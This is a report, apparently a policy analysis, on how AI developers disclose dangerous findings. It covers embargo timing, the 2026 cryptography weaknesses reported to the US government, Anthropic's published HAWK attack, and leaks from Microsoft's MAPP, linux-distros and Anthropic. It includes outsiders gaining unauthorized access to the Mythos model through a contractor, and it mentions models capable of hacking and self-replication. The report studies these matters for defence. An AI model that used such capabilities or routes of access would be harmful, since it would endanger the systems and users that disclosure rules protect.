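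Anthropic and Project Zero also disagree about how long to wait after a patch before publishing the full technical details. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days, down from 45, so that users have time to install the fix. Project Zero has abolished its own 30-day wait. Silvanovich argues that AI now lets attackers work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that the time between patch and exploit is best treated as zero, though she calls this model imperfect.

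Microsoft's figures support part of each position. *Vulnerability shielding* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that attackers can now build a working exploit within hours of learning about a flaw, and that 38% of critical exposures from Microsoft's monthly patches remain unpatched for more than five days. Microsoft published the figures to promote a product that protects unpatched machines, and it did not say how often attackers succeed before the patches are installed. If most attackers have capable models, Anthropic's 30-day wait will hide little from them and may deprive defenders of details they need to detect attacks. If many lack such models, the wait still protects users who are slow to install updates.

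Writing the patch also takes time. Anthropic reported in May that high- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average probably excludes the many flaws that have no patch yet, so the true average may be longer. Companies using Anthropic's tools on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes much of the difference in speed to the fact that open-source fixes go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. A 30-day deadline may therefore be realistic for a company with paid engineers but not for a volunteer with a long queue of reports.

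The volume of reports also makes it harder to negotiate each case individually, as CERT/CC does. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. It has stopped making publication depend on whether a flaw is fixed, partly because it could take several rounds of messages to agree with the vendor that it was. Anthropic still negotiates, and tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports. This is easier on maintainers, but it leaves more known flaws unreported for longer, and other people's models may find them before Anthropic reports them.

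## Confidential reports to government: the 2026 cryptography findings

While testing unreleased models in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. No vendor could patch these flaws. Cryptography keeps messages private and lets one machine verify the identity of another. Banks, phones and government networks rely on the same small set of algorithms, so a flaw in one algorithm affects many products. The companies reported the flaws privately to the US government, which later warned the public without naming the algorithms.

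Like Corvid's invented test, this work produced both a set of flaws and evidence that a model could find them. These flaws are much harder to fix than those in a remote-access product, whose maker can ship a patch, because a weak algorithm has to be replaced in every system that uses it, which takes years.

### From private talks to a public warning

The early history comes from the press. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios, reported that private talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects classified American systems. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken any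 encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work.

VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies complied with the pause, but Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that all three did. One source said Anthropic had held off since October, and both said Google's research had nearly stopped in November. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters.

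On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director gave the first official account. They said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The NSA also told operators of national security systems, which hold classified information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These algorithms are designed to withstand a future quantum computer, which could break many of today's. Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the move the same day. VandeHei says the warning came sooner than even the AI companies had expected.

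On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had made the discoveries. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They also said the weaknesses had always existed and did not affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies promised to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. They did not mention a pause in research.

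If VandeHei is right about the summer talks, the government and the companies kept the matter from the public for roughly three to six months. Outsiders can't calculate the period more exactly because the companies are withholding the dates of their discoveries. The companies are also withholding their methods, which had not become public by 7 December.

### How the statements described the danger

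The NSA's joint statement with the other agencies sounded reassuring about the threat, but its own press release the same day sounded urgent. Over the next three days, other bodies that knew something about the findings described the threat in their own words.

| Who | How they described the danger |
|---|---|
| NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" |
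| NSA alone | "A significant threat", taken together with quantum computing |
| Britain's NCSC | A new and valid discovery, but no immediate threat |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Not "an immediate threat to the public" |

These descriptions are compatible. The agencies' joint wording rules out a threat that is both immediate and widespread, but not an attack that only a few governments could afford today, or one that will endanger everybody in several years. In its own release, the NSA warned people who protect classified information that adversaries were already collecting encrypted material to decrypt later. An attack that becomes practical in ten years therefore threatens a message sent today that must stay secret for twenty.

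The two statements therefore differed in audience and emphasis, and there is no evidence that the agencies disagreed about the facts. Few readers could have known this, since neither statement specified the cost of an attack or who could carry one out. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) criticized another mismatch. The NSA's headline called for an "immediate" transition, but the attached guidance began with an inventory of existing cryptography and listed steps that would take months or years. The think tank worried that some operators would try to complete the transition immediately when they only needed to start it.

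### Who knew and what everyone else guessed

People outside the two companies and the NSA also knew about the findings. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA briefed the NCSC, whose chief technical officer confirmed the discovery to the Financial Times. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had also received a briefing. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as far as the author understands, the people who know are sworn to secrecy. Anyone who spoke out would risk losing access to information about one of the biggest events in their field.

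On 3 December, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the US government's civilian cryptography standards, expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised an earlier date for retiring the older algorithms. Soghoian points out that NIST named no algorithm and did not seem to address the private findings.

Outsiders speculated about the undisclosed discovery. Prince advised people to assume that it affected both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two families of algorithms that secure most of the web. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier then wrote that a reliable source had described one of those curves, P-256, as broken. He cautioned that cryptographers use the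 word differently from most people, often calling an algorithm broken when an attack is faster than it should be, even if it would still take too much computation to run.

Valsorda's guess may be wrong, but it shows why withholding an algorithm's name is difficult. Defenders need to be told which algorithm to replace, and attackers can read the same instructions. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA told operators to remove several cryptographic methods, including some that websites commonly use. Companies' own changes also provide clues. BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* that Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting a class of P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. This shows attackers which algorithm Google wants to replace soon, though it doesn't prove that P-256 is weak. An originator can keep an attack method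 secret for much longer than it can hide which systems are at risk.

### What the missing details cost

Much of the early confusion came from mixing up two findings. On 30 November, two days before the agencies' warning, Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's announcement to that research. Anthropic and OpenAI said three days later that the two were unrelated. Until then, a reader could have concluded that the post-quantum algorithms were the problem, even though the government was telling everyone to adopt them.

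Some of the guesses were much more alarming. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes claims that RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography had failed completely, and that banks and much of the internet might be vulnerable within days. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports experts saying there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. According to Reuters, the announcement triggered a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography. Some of that fall might have happened even if the agencies had given full details, since the news itself was bad.

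Soghoian is more worried about a rushed migration. Replacing cryptography across a large organisation can take important systems offline, and a panicked organisation has less time for testing. Agencies also have few vendors to choose from. R Street reports that only 16 post-quantum products had the required federal security certification as of September.

The missing details also made it hard to decide what to replace first. BagheeraAltered notes that the companies did not say which algorithms were weak, whether an attack needs a quantum computer or what it would cost. If only one family of curves were affected, an operator might start with the systems that use it. Without that information, the safest course is to treat every older public-key algorithm as suspect, but a limited staff must then divide its time among all the systems that use them.

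In another respect, withholding the details did little harm, because the remedy did not depend on them. R Street observes that operators needed to take the same steps however much urgency the AI discoveries added. The government had already ordered federal agencies to complete the move by 2030, five years earlier than first planned. The warning also had some of its intended effect. Cloudflare, for instance, moved its target up from 2029 to 2027.

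Even so, publishing a rough estimate of the cost of an attack would probably have prevented the worst rumours on 2 December without revealing the method. The agencies may have feared that even this would help a foreign government decide whether to invest in the problem. But they had already announced that the weaknesses existed, so the estimate would probably have helped only a little more.

### Two results that Anthropic published

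Anthropic had taken a very different approach to HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Digital signatures prove who produced a message and that nobody has changed it. HAWK was a candidate for a US post-quantum standard and had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Claude Mythos Preview had found the attack in 60 hours, working with one researcher, at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after publication, PostQuantum.com later reported.

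Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the work of breaking it. Halving the number of bits therefore reduces that work by far more than half. If an attack cuts a scheme from 128 bits to 64, breaking it takes about 2⁶⁴ steps, the square root of the original 2¹²⁸. A 64-bit scheme is too weak for a new standard.

Publishing the attack on HAWK was safe because no deployed product used the scheme, and its designers could fix the problem by dropping it. Publication also let other cryptographers check the attack and look for similar weaknesses in the remaining candidates.

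The lattice research was a harder case because organisations were already adopting the standards it concerned. Anthropic published it anyway, reporting no practical way to break the standards but saying it had become "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. Outside cryptographers judged the work interesting but no threat to cryptography in use.

| | HAWK attack | Lattice research | Withheld weaknesses |
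|---|---|---|---|
| In use when found? | No | Yes, in early adoption | Yes |
| Practical danger | None to existing products | None known | Not immediate, according to the companies |
| What the public received | The attack | The research papers | A warning that the weaknesses exist |
| Could outsiders check it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Response | Designers withdrew the scheme | NIST kept its standards | Government urged a faster migration |

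Anthropic therefore does not treat every cryptographic result as secret. Its choices are consistent with a rule of publishing a result unless it could help someone attack a system that people rely on, though the company has not stated such a rule. The rule would be hard to apply to capability findings. HAWK's designers could make the attack on it useless by withdrawing the scheme, but nobody can withdraw all the software that a hacking model might attack.

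### A government agency with two jobs

The NSA has an interest in what developers tell it. The agency says it handles both foreign signals intelligence, which includes intercepting and decoding other countries' communications, and cybersecurity. A newly discovered weakness can serve either purpose. Helping everyone fix it would make Americans safer but foreign targets harder to spy on, while keeping it secret might let the agency read foreign messages but would leave American systems exposed.

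The NSA has put spying ahead of security before. According to Kostyuk and Landau (2022), documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 revealed that the agency had subverted Dual_EC_DRBG, a NIST standard for generating the random numbers that secure communications depend on. The NSA's interference made supposedly protected messages easy to decrypt. The discovery led some governments and companies to want their own standards, although Kostyuk and Landau found no credible alternative to NIST a decade later.

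A later case is less certain. In April 2014, programmers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that exposed passwords and keys in the memory of many web servers. Soghoian recalls a Bloomberg report, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA had known of the flaw for at least two years and exploited it. The NSA denied this.

Soghoian asks whether the NSA had also found the 2026 weaknesses before the AI companies did. If it had, and had disclosed them, organisations could have begun a careful migration years ago. Nobody without access to classified information can answer this. The NCSC's technical chief called the discovery new. That is some evidence that the NSA had not told its British partner about the weaknesses earlier, but it is not evidence that the NSA was unaware of them.

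The agency's conduct since the companies' report suggests otherwise. It issued a public warning and told operators to replace the older algorithms, which will eventually make the weaknesses less useful for spying. A cynic could reply that it did so only because two companies already knew and the secret was unlikely to last. Whatever its motive, the NSA was less able to bury the finding because the companies knew about it independently.

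### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it secret for the time being. Officials from intelligence, law enforcement and civilian departments review flaws that the government knows about but the public does not. They weigh a flaw's value for spying or police work against the harm it could do to companies and ordinary users if it stays unfixed.

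A charter the White House published in 2017 presumes that disclosure is usually in the national interest. It also has the NSA run the process's secretariat and recognises that agreements with partners may limit what the government can disclose. Soghoian thinks the process is tilted towards secrecy.

The process might not have helped anyway. Soghoian thinks it probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. If that's right, no formal review would force the NSA's code-breakers to argue their case against the departments that protect banks and hospitals. The three agencies' joint statement shows they consulted one another, but the public cannot tell whether anyone argued for saying more.

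The process also gives a developer no assurance that its report will lead to a repair, and no date when it may publish, because the process governs what the government does with a flaw. A coordinator such as CERT/CC normally sets a deadline at the start of an embargo. Anthropic and OpenAI have not announced a date for releasing their methods.

A developer can reduce its dependence on one agency by reporting to several. In VandeHei's account, the companies told both the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center tests AI models and has no code-breaking mission, so it has less reason than the NSA to want a weakness left open. But it may not have had the expertise to judge the findings alone. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models and handle an encryption crisis.

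Hacking findings create a similar conflict. An agency that breaks into foreign networks might want to use a developer's exploits itself and prefer that vendors learn about the flaws later. The developer would reduce that temptation by sending exploits directly to the vendor and giving the agency only the score and the test conditions. Self-replication findings are less useful to a spy agency, because an AI system that copies itself without control is poorly suited to precise operations. The agency might still be interested in the computing resources or flaws that the model used.

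Governments can also act against the company that reports. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. Developers may welcome a capable reviewer, but a company that expects a report to delay its next product has a reason to keep the report vague, in addition to any legal risk.

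### Restricting the finding or the research

Reuters reports that the NSA is considering proposals that go beyond keeping the existing findings secret. They would require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, limit customers' ability to find weaknesses, and give the NSA a "first look" at significant results. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

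The case for restriction is serious. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the American companies' work and use it to break encryption. A published attack could harm millions of people who have no replacement encryption yet, and it could not be withdrawn. Upgrading a system protects its future messages but not the ones an adversary has already stored, and each year the attack stays secret gives some of that stored material time to lose its value. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a podcast on 6 December that the government was right to decide "who sees what when", and called code-breaking research a huge national security issue.

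Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts that disclosure requires care but opposes slowing the research itself. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (Fortune, 4 December), she argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Cryptographers trust an algorithm because many skilled people have tried to break it and failed. If American researchers stop trying, an adversary may be the first to succeed, and defenders would have no warning.

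Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser in their joint statement. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and begun adding safeguards to prevent those models from developing new attacks on common cryptography. But they defend testing their models' cryptographic abilities, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to act. Both companies have a commercial interest in continuing this research, but an outside cryptographer has made a similar argument.

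As with an embargo, independent discovery could end the secrecy. If the chance of that were 0.1% a day, the weaknesses would have about an 81% chance of staying secret until the end of June 2027, when the two companies plan to finish their own migration. They would have about a one in three chance of staying secret for three years, until close to the federal deadline of 2030. The real rate of discovery may be higher, because two companies found weaknesses separately within months, although they have not said whether these were the same ones.

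A pause could also let foreign developers catch up. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right and the gap applies to cryptography, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would simply do the research that Americans could not.

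These objections are much stronger against a long research pause than against a temporary limit on publishing the method. A clearance rule would also exclude many of the people best able to check the work, since American AI companies employ experts from all over the world. According to the Reuters story, some foreign cryptographers could lose the right to read their own results if those results were classified.

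## How restricted information leaks

The cryptographic methods that Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the government stayed secret for months. Other restricted security information has leaked within hours or days, and often nobody has established how.

### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

Microsoft launched the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) in 2008 to give security software companies advance details of flaws in its products, so they could update their software to block attacks. The details sometimes include proof-of-concept code, which shows that an attack works. A leak can therefore save an attacker much of the work.

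Microsoft has confirmed one leak, in 2012. In March of that year, code for attacking a Windows flaw appeared in public, and Microsoft (2012) said it seemed to match information shared with MAPP members under a non-disclosure agreement. SecurityWeek reported that the code contained markers used by Microsoft's security response centre. The leak mainly endangered customers who had not installed the patch for the flaw. In May, Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) announced the expulsion of Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese company, for breaching the agreement. Microsoft also tightened its controls. Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak* adds that Microsoft would not say how it had identified DPTech or what exactly the firm had done.

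The 2021 leak is only suspected. On 23 February, Microsoft sent attack code for unpatched flaws in Exchange, its email server, to some members of the programme, which then had about 80 members, about 10 of them in China, according to Gizmodo. Investigators quoted in Security Affairs' *Is there a link between Microsoft Exchange exploits and PoC code* noticed that tools used in attacks from 28 February resembled this code. But those attacks were a second wave, so some attackers already knew about the flaws. DEVCORE, the security company that had reported the flaws to Microsoft in December, denied leaking anything and said it had not been hacked, according to Breaking Defense (2021). Microsoft said it had no indication of a leak from inside the company.

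The evidence for a leak in 2025 is stronger, but still circumstantial. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative says Microsoft told members about flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. ProPublica reports that Microsoft's analysis found Chinese hackers exploiting SharePoint as early as 7 July, a day before the patch came out. In Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*, Childs called a leak by a member "the likeliest scenario".

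The later attackers could instead have studied the 8 July patch and found a way around it. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the patch fixed the flaws only partly, and Microsoft had to issue an emergency update on 20 July. The attacks on 7 July came before the patch, but independent discovery or theft could explain them. Cyber Security News reports that the security firm Eye Security counted more than 400 compromised systems. Even if a member did leak, it is unclear how many of those attacks depended on the leak.

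Microsoft changed its rules without publicly blaming anyone. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that Microsoft limited access for members in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China. According to Windows Central, these members now get a general written description when the patch comes out, instead of proof-of-concept code. About a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the programme. A stricter contract would not have solved the problem, because a company under such a law might have to report a flaw regardless of what it had promised Microsoft.

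### Meltdown, Spectre and the clues in public patches

An embargo can fail even when every recipient keeps quiet. Meltdown and Spectre, the processor flaws for which Project Zero extended its usual deadline, let malicious programs read sensitive data from a computer's memory. Affected companies first heard of the flaws in June 2017 and planned to publish on 9 January 2018. They moved the date to 3 January because outsiders had realised that developers were preparing patches for a serious processor flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*.

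Linux developers normally work in public, and Willison (2018) describes their patches as the biggest clue to the undisclosed security problem, quoting an observer who saw in them "all the markings of a security patch being readied". Google (2018) said it published early because press reports and speculation had raised the risk of attacks. According to All About Circuits, many of the people preparing patches had counted on six more days and were still testing their work.

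The companies had also left out organizations that could have helped. Seven of the companies told Congress that they had not informed CERT/CC or its government counterpart, US-CERT, before the public announcement. Two congressional committee chairmen later warned CERT/CC that late notice to companies that need to test patches "can significantly increase the risks", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*.

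Linux developers responded by writing a separate procedure for hardware flaws, published in the kernel documentation as *Embargoed hardware issues*. Under this procedure, developers prepare patches in a private repository and discuss each case on its own encrypted mailing list. They must not use shared resources such as an employer's build machines. The community cannot sign non-disclosure agreements, so participants pledge to keep the secret. Anyone who breaks the pledge loses access to the current case and future ones.

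### The rules and record of linux-distros

Ordinary Linux flaws often go through linux-distros, a private mailing list for organisations that distribute versions of the operating system. Its members include Debian, Amazon and a Microsoft team, according to Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*. Openwall, the project that hosts the list, sets stricter rules than TLP:

- An embargo may last at most 14 days, and preferably less than 7.
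- Members may tell only colleagues who need to know, and may use the information only to fix the flaw, with a narrow exception for protecting their most essential systems.
- Members may not ship a fix early, even without saying what it is for.
- The list's software encrypts each message separately for every subscriber.
- A member who leaks must promptly tell the list and the person who reported the flaw, investigate, and explain how it will prevent another leak.

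The rule on use would forbid training a commercial model on the material, which TLP does not forbid. The duty to report a leak also matters, because TLP has no penalties and does not ensure that an originator learns of a leak.

Openwall (2026) also publishes the dates of past embargoes, a better record than most networks offer. The list handled 139 embargoed reports from January to October 2026, with a median embargo of 6.7 days. At least five embargoes visibly ended early. A few other reports took weeks to reach the public list, well past the 14-day limit.

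One of the shortest embargoes, in May, lasted four hours. In late April, security researcher Hyunwoo Kim had privately reported two Linux flaws, known together as Dirty Frag, to the kernel's maintainers. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) reports that Kim also sent patches to a mailing list for networking developers. On 7 May, Kim told linux-distros about the flaws and proposed a five-day embargo. The same day, a developer named Trevor published details of one of the flaws after spotting it in a code commit, a recorded change to the software. Trevor had never heard of the embargo and told iTnews that "anyone can read code commits" (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*). Kim then released everything, with the maintainers' agreement, although one of the flaws still had no patch.

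Openwall generally treats a flaw as public once its fix is in a public repository. It has made exceptions for flaws that the Linux kernel's security team is handling, on the theory that outsiders may not recognise the fix. Trevor did recognise one, reportedly without using AI. AI could make such discoveries more common, because a model can examine far more code changes than a person.

Some embargoes may end early without any clue or leak, because someone else finds the same flaw. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable version of the Linux kernel, told developers that different groups now report the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Jeremy Stanley of the Open Infrastructure Foundation was tempted to stop using embargoes for flaws found with language models. Another developer, Greg Dahlman, objected that AI had made flaws easier to find but not much faster to patch,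 and that dropping embargoes would not fix that.

### Leaks at AI developers

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked its own dangerous-capability finding. In *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store. They included a draft announcement that described Claude Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The publishing software made files public unless someone changed a setting. Anthropic blamed human error and closed access to the files after Fortune contacted it.

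The draft revealed the top layer of the finding 12 days before Anthropic announced the model. It described the danger in general terms, much as the announcement later did, so the direct harm was probably small. But within a week of the draft's discovery, a packaging mistake exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Fortune (2026). An originator's own mistakes can evidently pose as serious a risk as its recipients do.

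Bloomberg reported that a small group on the chat service Discord gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model itself on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group guessed the model's location, partly from information that hackers had taken from the AI training startup Mercor. According to The Next Web, the group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

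The group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model had not used it for hacking, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). But these outsiders apparently got access before CISA did, as Tech Brew (2026) pointed out, which is more awkward for restricted distribution. David Lindner, a security chief interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. However, the group reportedly got in through a contractor, so a shorter list of partner companies might not have prevented the leak.

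### Which parts of a finding each route exposes

| How information escapes | Example | Strength of the evidence | Part of an AI finding most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recipient breaks its agreement | Windows attack code, 2012 | Microsoft confirmed the breach | Exploits and elicitation methods, which others can use directly |
| Thieves take it from a recipient or supplier | Mercor data that helped outsiders find Mythos | Press report | Anything in stored files |
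| Outsiders infer it | Meltdown and Spectre, Dirty Frag | Well documented | The existence of a capability |
| Staff talk to the press | The 2026 cryptography talks | Reporters cited unnamed sources | The existence of a capability and the official response |
| The originator makes a mistake | The Mythos draft | Anthropic admitted the error | Whatever the exposed files contain |

It may be harder to keep outsiders from inferring AI findings than software flaws. Members of linux-distros can hold back their fixes until the agreed day. Defenders who learn that a model can hack or replicate itself have no final fix to wait for, so they need to act at once, and others may notice. A cloud company might start checking customers more strictly, or a rival developer might postpone a release. The originator should therefore expect outsiders to learn early that the capability exists, and should have a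 public statement ready before telling anyone.

The people who told reporters about the cryptography talks did not expose the methods. Giving most recipients only the conclusion limits what they can reveal.

### How the risk grows with the number of recipients

If each of *n* recipients independently leaks with probability *p*, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 2%, that chance is about 11% for 6 recipients and 70% for 60.

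The linux-distros record gives a rough idea of a realistic *p*. If the list had 20 members and they had caused all five early endings, each member would have leaked in about 0.2% of embargoes. Those embargoes lasted only 8.6 days on average, so at the same daily rate, a recipient keeping a secret for six months would leak it about 4% of the time. This estimate is somewhat too high because it counts the Dirty Frag disclosure, which no member caused. However, it could also miss leaks, since a member could pass a flaw to an attacker without anyone noticing.

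In practice, some recipients are more likely to leak than others, and one recipient can account for most of the total risk. If one of the 6 recipients has a 20% chance of leaking and the others still have 2%, the overall risk rises from 11% to 28%. Removing that recipient reduces the risk far more than removing one of the others. Microsoft's 2025 limits fit this reasoning if its judgement about the Chinese members' legal duties is right.

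Treating each recipient as an independent risk can overstate or understate the chance of a leak. If copies could escape only through a break-in at a shared storage provider, and that had a 2% chance of happening, the risk would be 2% whether there were 6 recipients or 60. But people may take less care in a large group because nobody could easily trace a leak to them. If that raised each recipient's chance of leaking (*p*) to 4%, the risk for 60 recipients would be 91%.

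The risk of a leak also depends on how many people each organisation tells. If 40 organisations each tell 50 people, and each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 86%. If each organisation tells only 10 people, the chance falls to 33%, even though all 40 organisations still receive the finding.

Information can also get out without a recipient leaking it, through the originator's mistakes, inference or independent discovery. If the chance of that is *q*, the total risk becomes 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals *q* when there are no recipients.

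This formula also shows when one more recipient is worth adding. Let *H* be the harm a leak would do and *b* the benefit of telling the new recipient. The secret would otherwise survive with probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the newcomer would leak it with probability *p*. The benefit outweighs the added risk if

*b* > *pH*(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 6 existing recipients, *p* at 2% and *q* at zero, the benefit must exceed about 1.8% of the harm. Suppose a leak of Corvid's score would do 100 units of harm, and a leak of its working exploit 1,000. A cloud company that could do 5 units of good with either one should get the score, because the benefit exceeds the threshold of about 1.8 units, but not the exploit, for which the threshold is about 18.

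The rule can mislead an originator that adds recipients one at a time, because it can seem to justify an ever longer list. After 60 recipients, the benefit required from telling the next recipient falls to 0.6% of the harm, because the secret has probably leaked already. The originator should also check that the total benefit of telling all 60 exceeds 70% of the harm. The formula treats early and late leaks as equally harmful, so it overstates the danger for information that soon becomes obsolete, such as a model's score.

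### Which precautions have worked

The evidence for shorter recipient lists is mixed. Meltdown and Spectre stayed secret for about seven months although at least seven large companies knew, and the embargo ended because of public patches, not a leak by a recipient. In 2021, Microsoft sent its attack code to only some members and still had to investigate a possible leak. These cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of list size. Leaving out CERT/CC in 2018 also meant that an experienced coordinator could not help.

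In 2012, markers in Microsoft's code showed that the public code had come from its version. As far as anyone outside Microsoft knows, the markers did not identify DPTech by themselves. An originator could go further and give each recipient a slightly different copy. Exploits and transcripts are long enough to hide such differences, though a careful leaker could rewrite them. The method would be little use for tracing a leaked score, because a recipient can repeat "nine out of ten runs" without copying anything. Marks also help only after a leak, and only if the originator sees the leaked copy.

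Delaying the details limits what recipients can leak. The members that Microsoft restricted in 2025 cannot leak proof-of-concept code they never received, although their customers may get protection later. Microsoft has not shown that the restriction made attacks before patches less common. Openwall lets a person who reports a flaw publish the description first and hold back the exploit, and suggests a delay of 1 to 30 days. Most linux-distros embargoes in 2026 had no visible early end, which supports keeping secrets for days rather than months. A dangerous capability often needs a longer delay because no patch is coming, so this record may not apply to it.

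Private repositories directly address the risk that people will infer restricted information from patches. The ordinary Linux process left Kim's patches visible, but the hardware process would have hidden them. Nobody has published a comparable count of how often embargoes end early under the hardware process, so its success rate is unknown.

The evidence that expulsion deters leaks comes mostly from organizations that use it. The Linux hardware team calls exclusion "a highly effective deterrent" but gives no figures. It may be right about its own community, where a developer's reputation depends on taking part. Microsoft expelled DPTech in 2012 and still had to investigate possible leaks in 2021 and 2025, though there might have been more if it hadn't expelled DPTech. If the Frontier Model Forum expelled a member, the other five firms would lose a source of findings and a way to warn a developer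 they may urgently need to reach. They could instead stop sending an offender exploits and elicitation methods but keep sending it warnings, much as Microsoft did with its Chinese members.

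## Why members receive more than they give

Even a network that never leaks is of little use if its members don't share their findings. Members free-ride when they take shared information but contribute little or nothing. Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a US government system for exchanging technical signs of cyberattacks, may be an extreme case, since only 9 of its 252 participants contributed anything in 2018. Economists had described the incentive to withhold information fifteen years earlier, but they disagreed about whether competition between members strengthens it.

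### Two economic models of sharing

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each protect one set of data. Each firm tries to minimise its total expected cost:

*P*(*x*, *θy*) × *L* + *x*

Here *x* is what the firm spends on security, *y* is what its partner spends, and *θ* is the fraction of its security information that the partner shares. *P*, the chance of a breach, falls as *x* or *θy* rises, and *L* is the loss a breach would cause.

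Suppose two firms would each spend 10 on protection if they worked alone. If each shares half of its information, and a unit received protects a firm as well as a unit it spends itself, each needs to spend only 6.67 because it receives the other 3.33 from its partner. Both are as safe as before at two-thirds of the cost. In some other versions of the model, the firms end up safer. In others, they end up slightly less safe because they cut their own spending by more than the shared information makes up for. Their total costs fall in every version.

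These savings depend on someone enforcing the agreement. Gordon and colleagues conclude that when two firms can each choose how much to share, neither shares anything. Although sharing is free in their model, a firm loses by it because its partner responds by spending less on its own security, and so has less to share in return.

The model leaves out the possibility that one firm gains customers when the other suffers a breach. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that this would be another reason not to share.

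*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models how competition affects sharing between two firms that sell similar products. The firms first decide how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set their prices. If a firm shares information, it may leak and drive customers away. Sharing also helps the firm's rival, because customers have more confidence in a company that learns from others' security problems. But the rival can then raise its price, which lets the firm that shared charge more too. Firms with more similar products share more because they gain more from avoiding a price war. Larger firms also share more because they earn the benefit on more sales.

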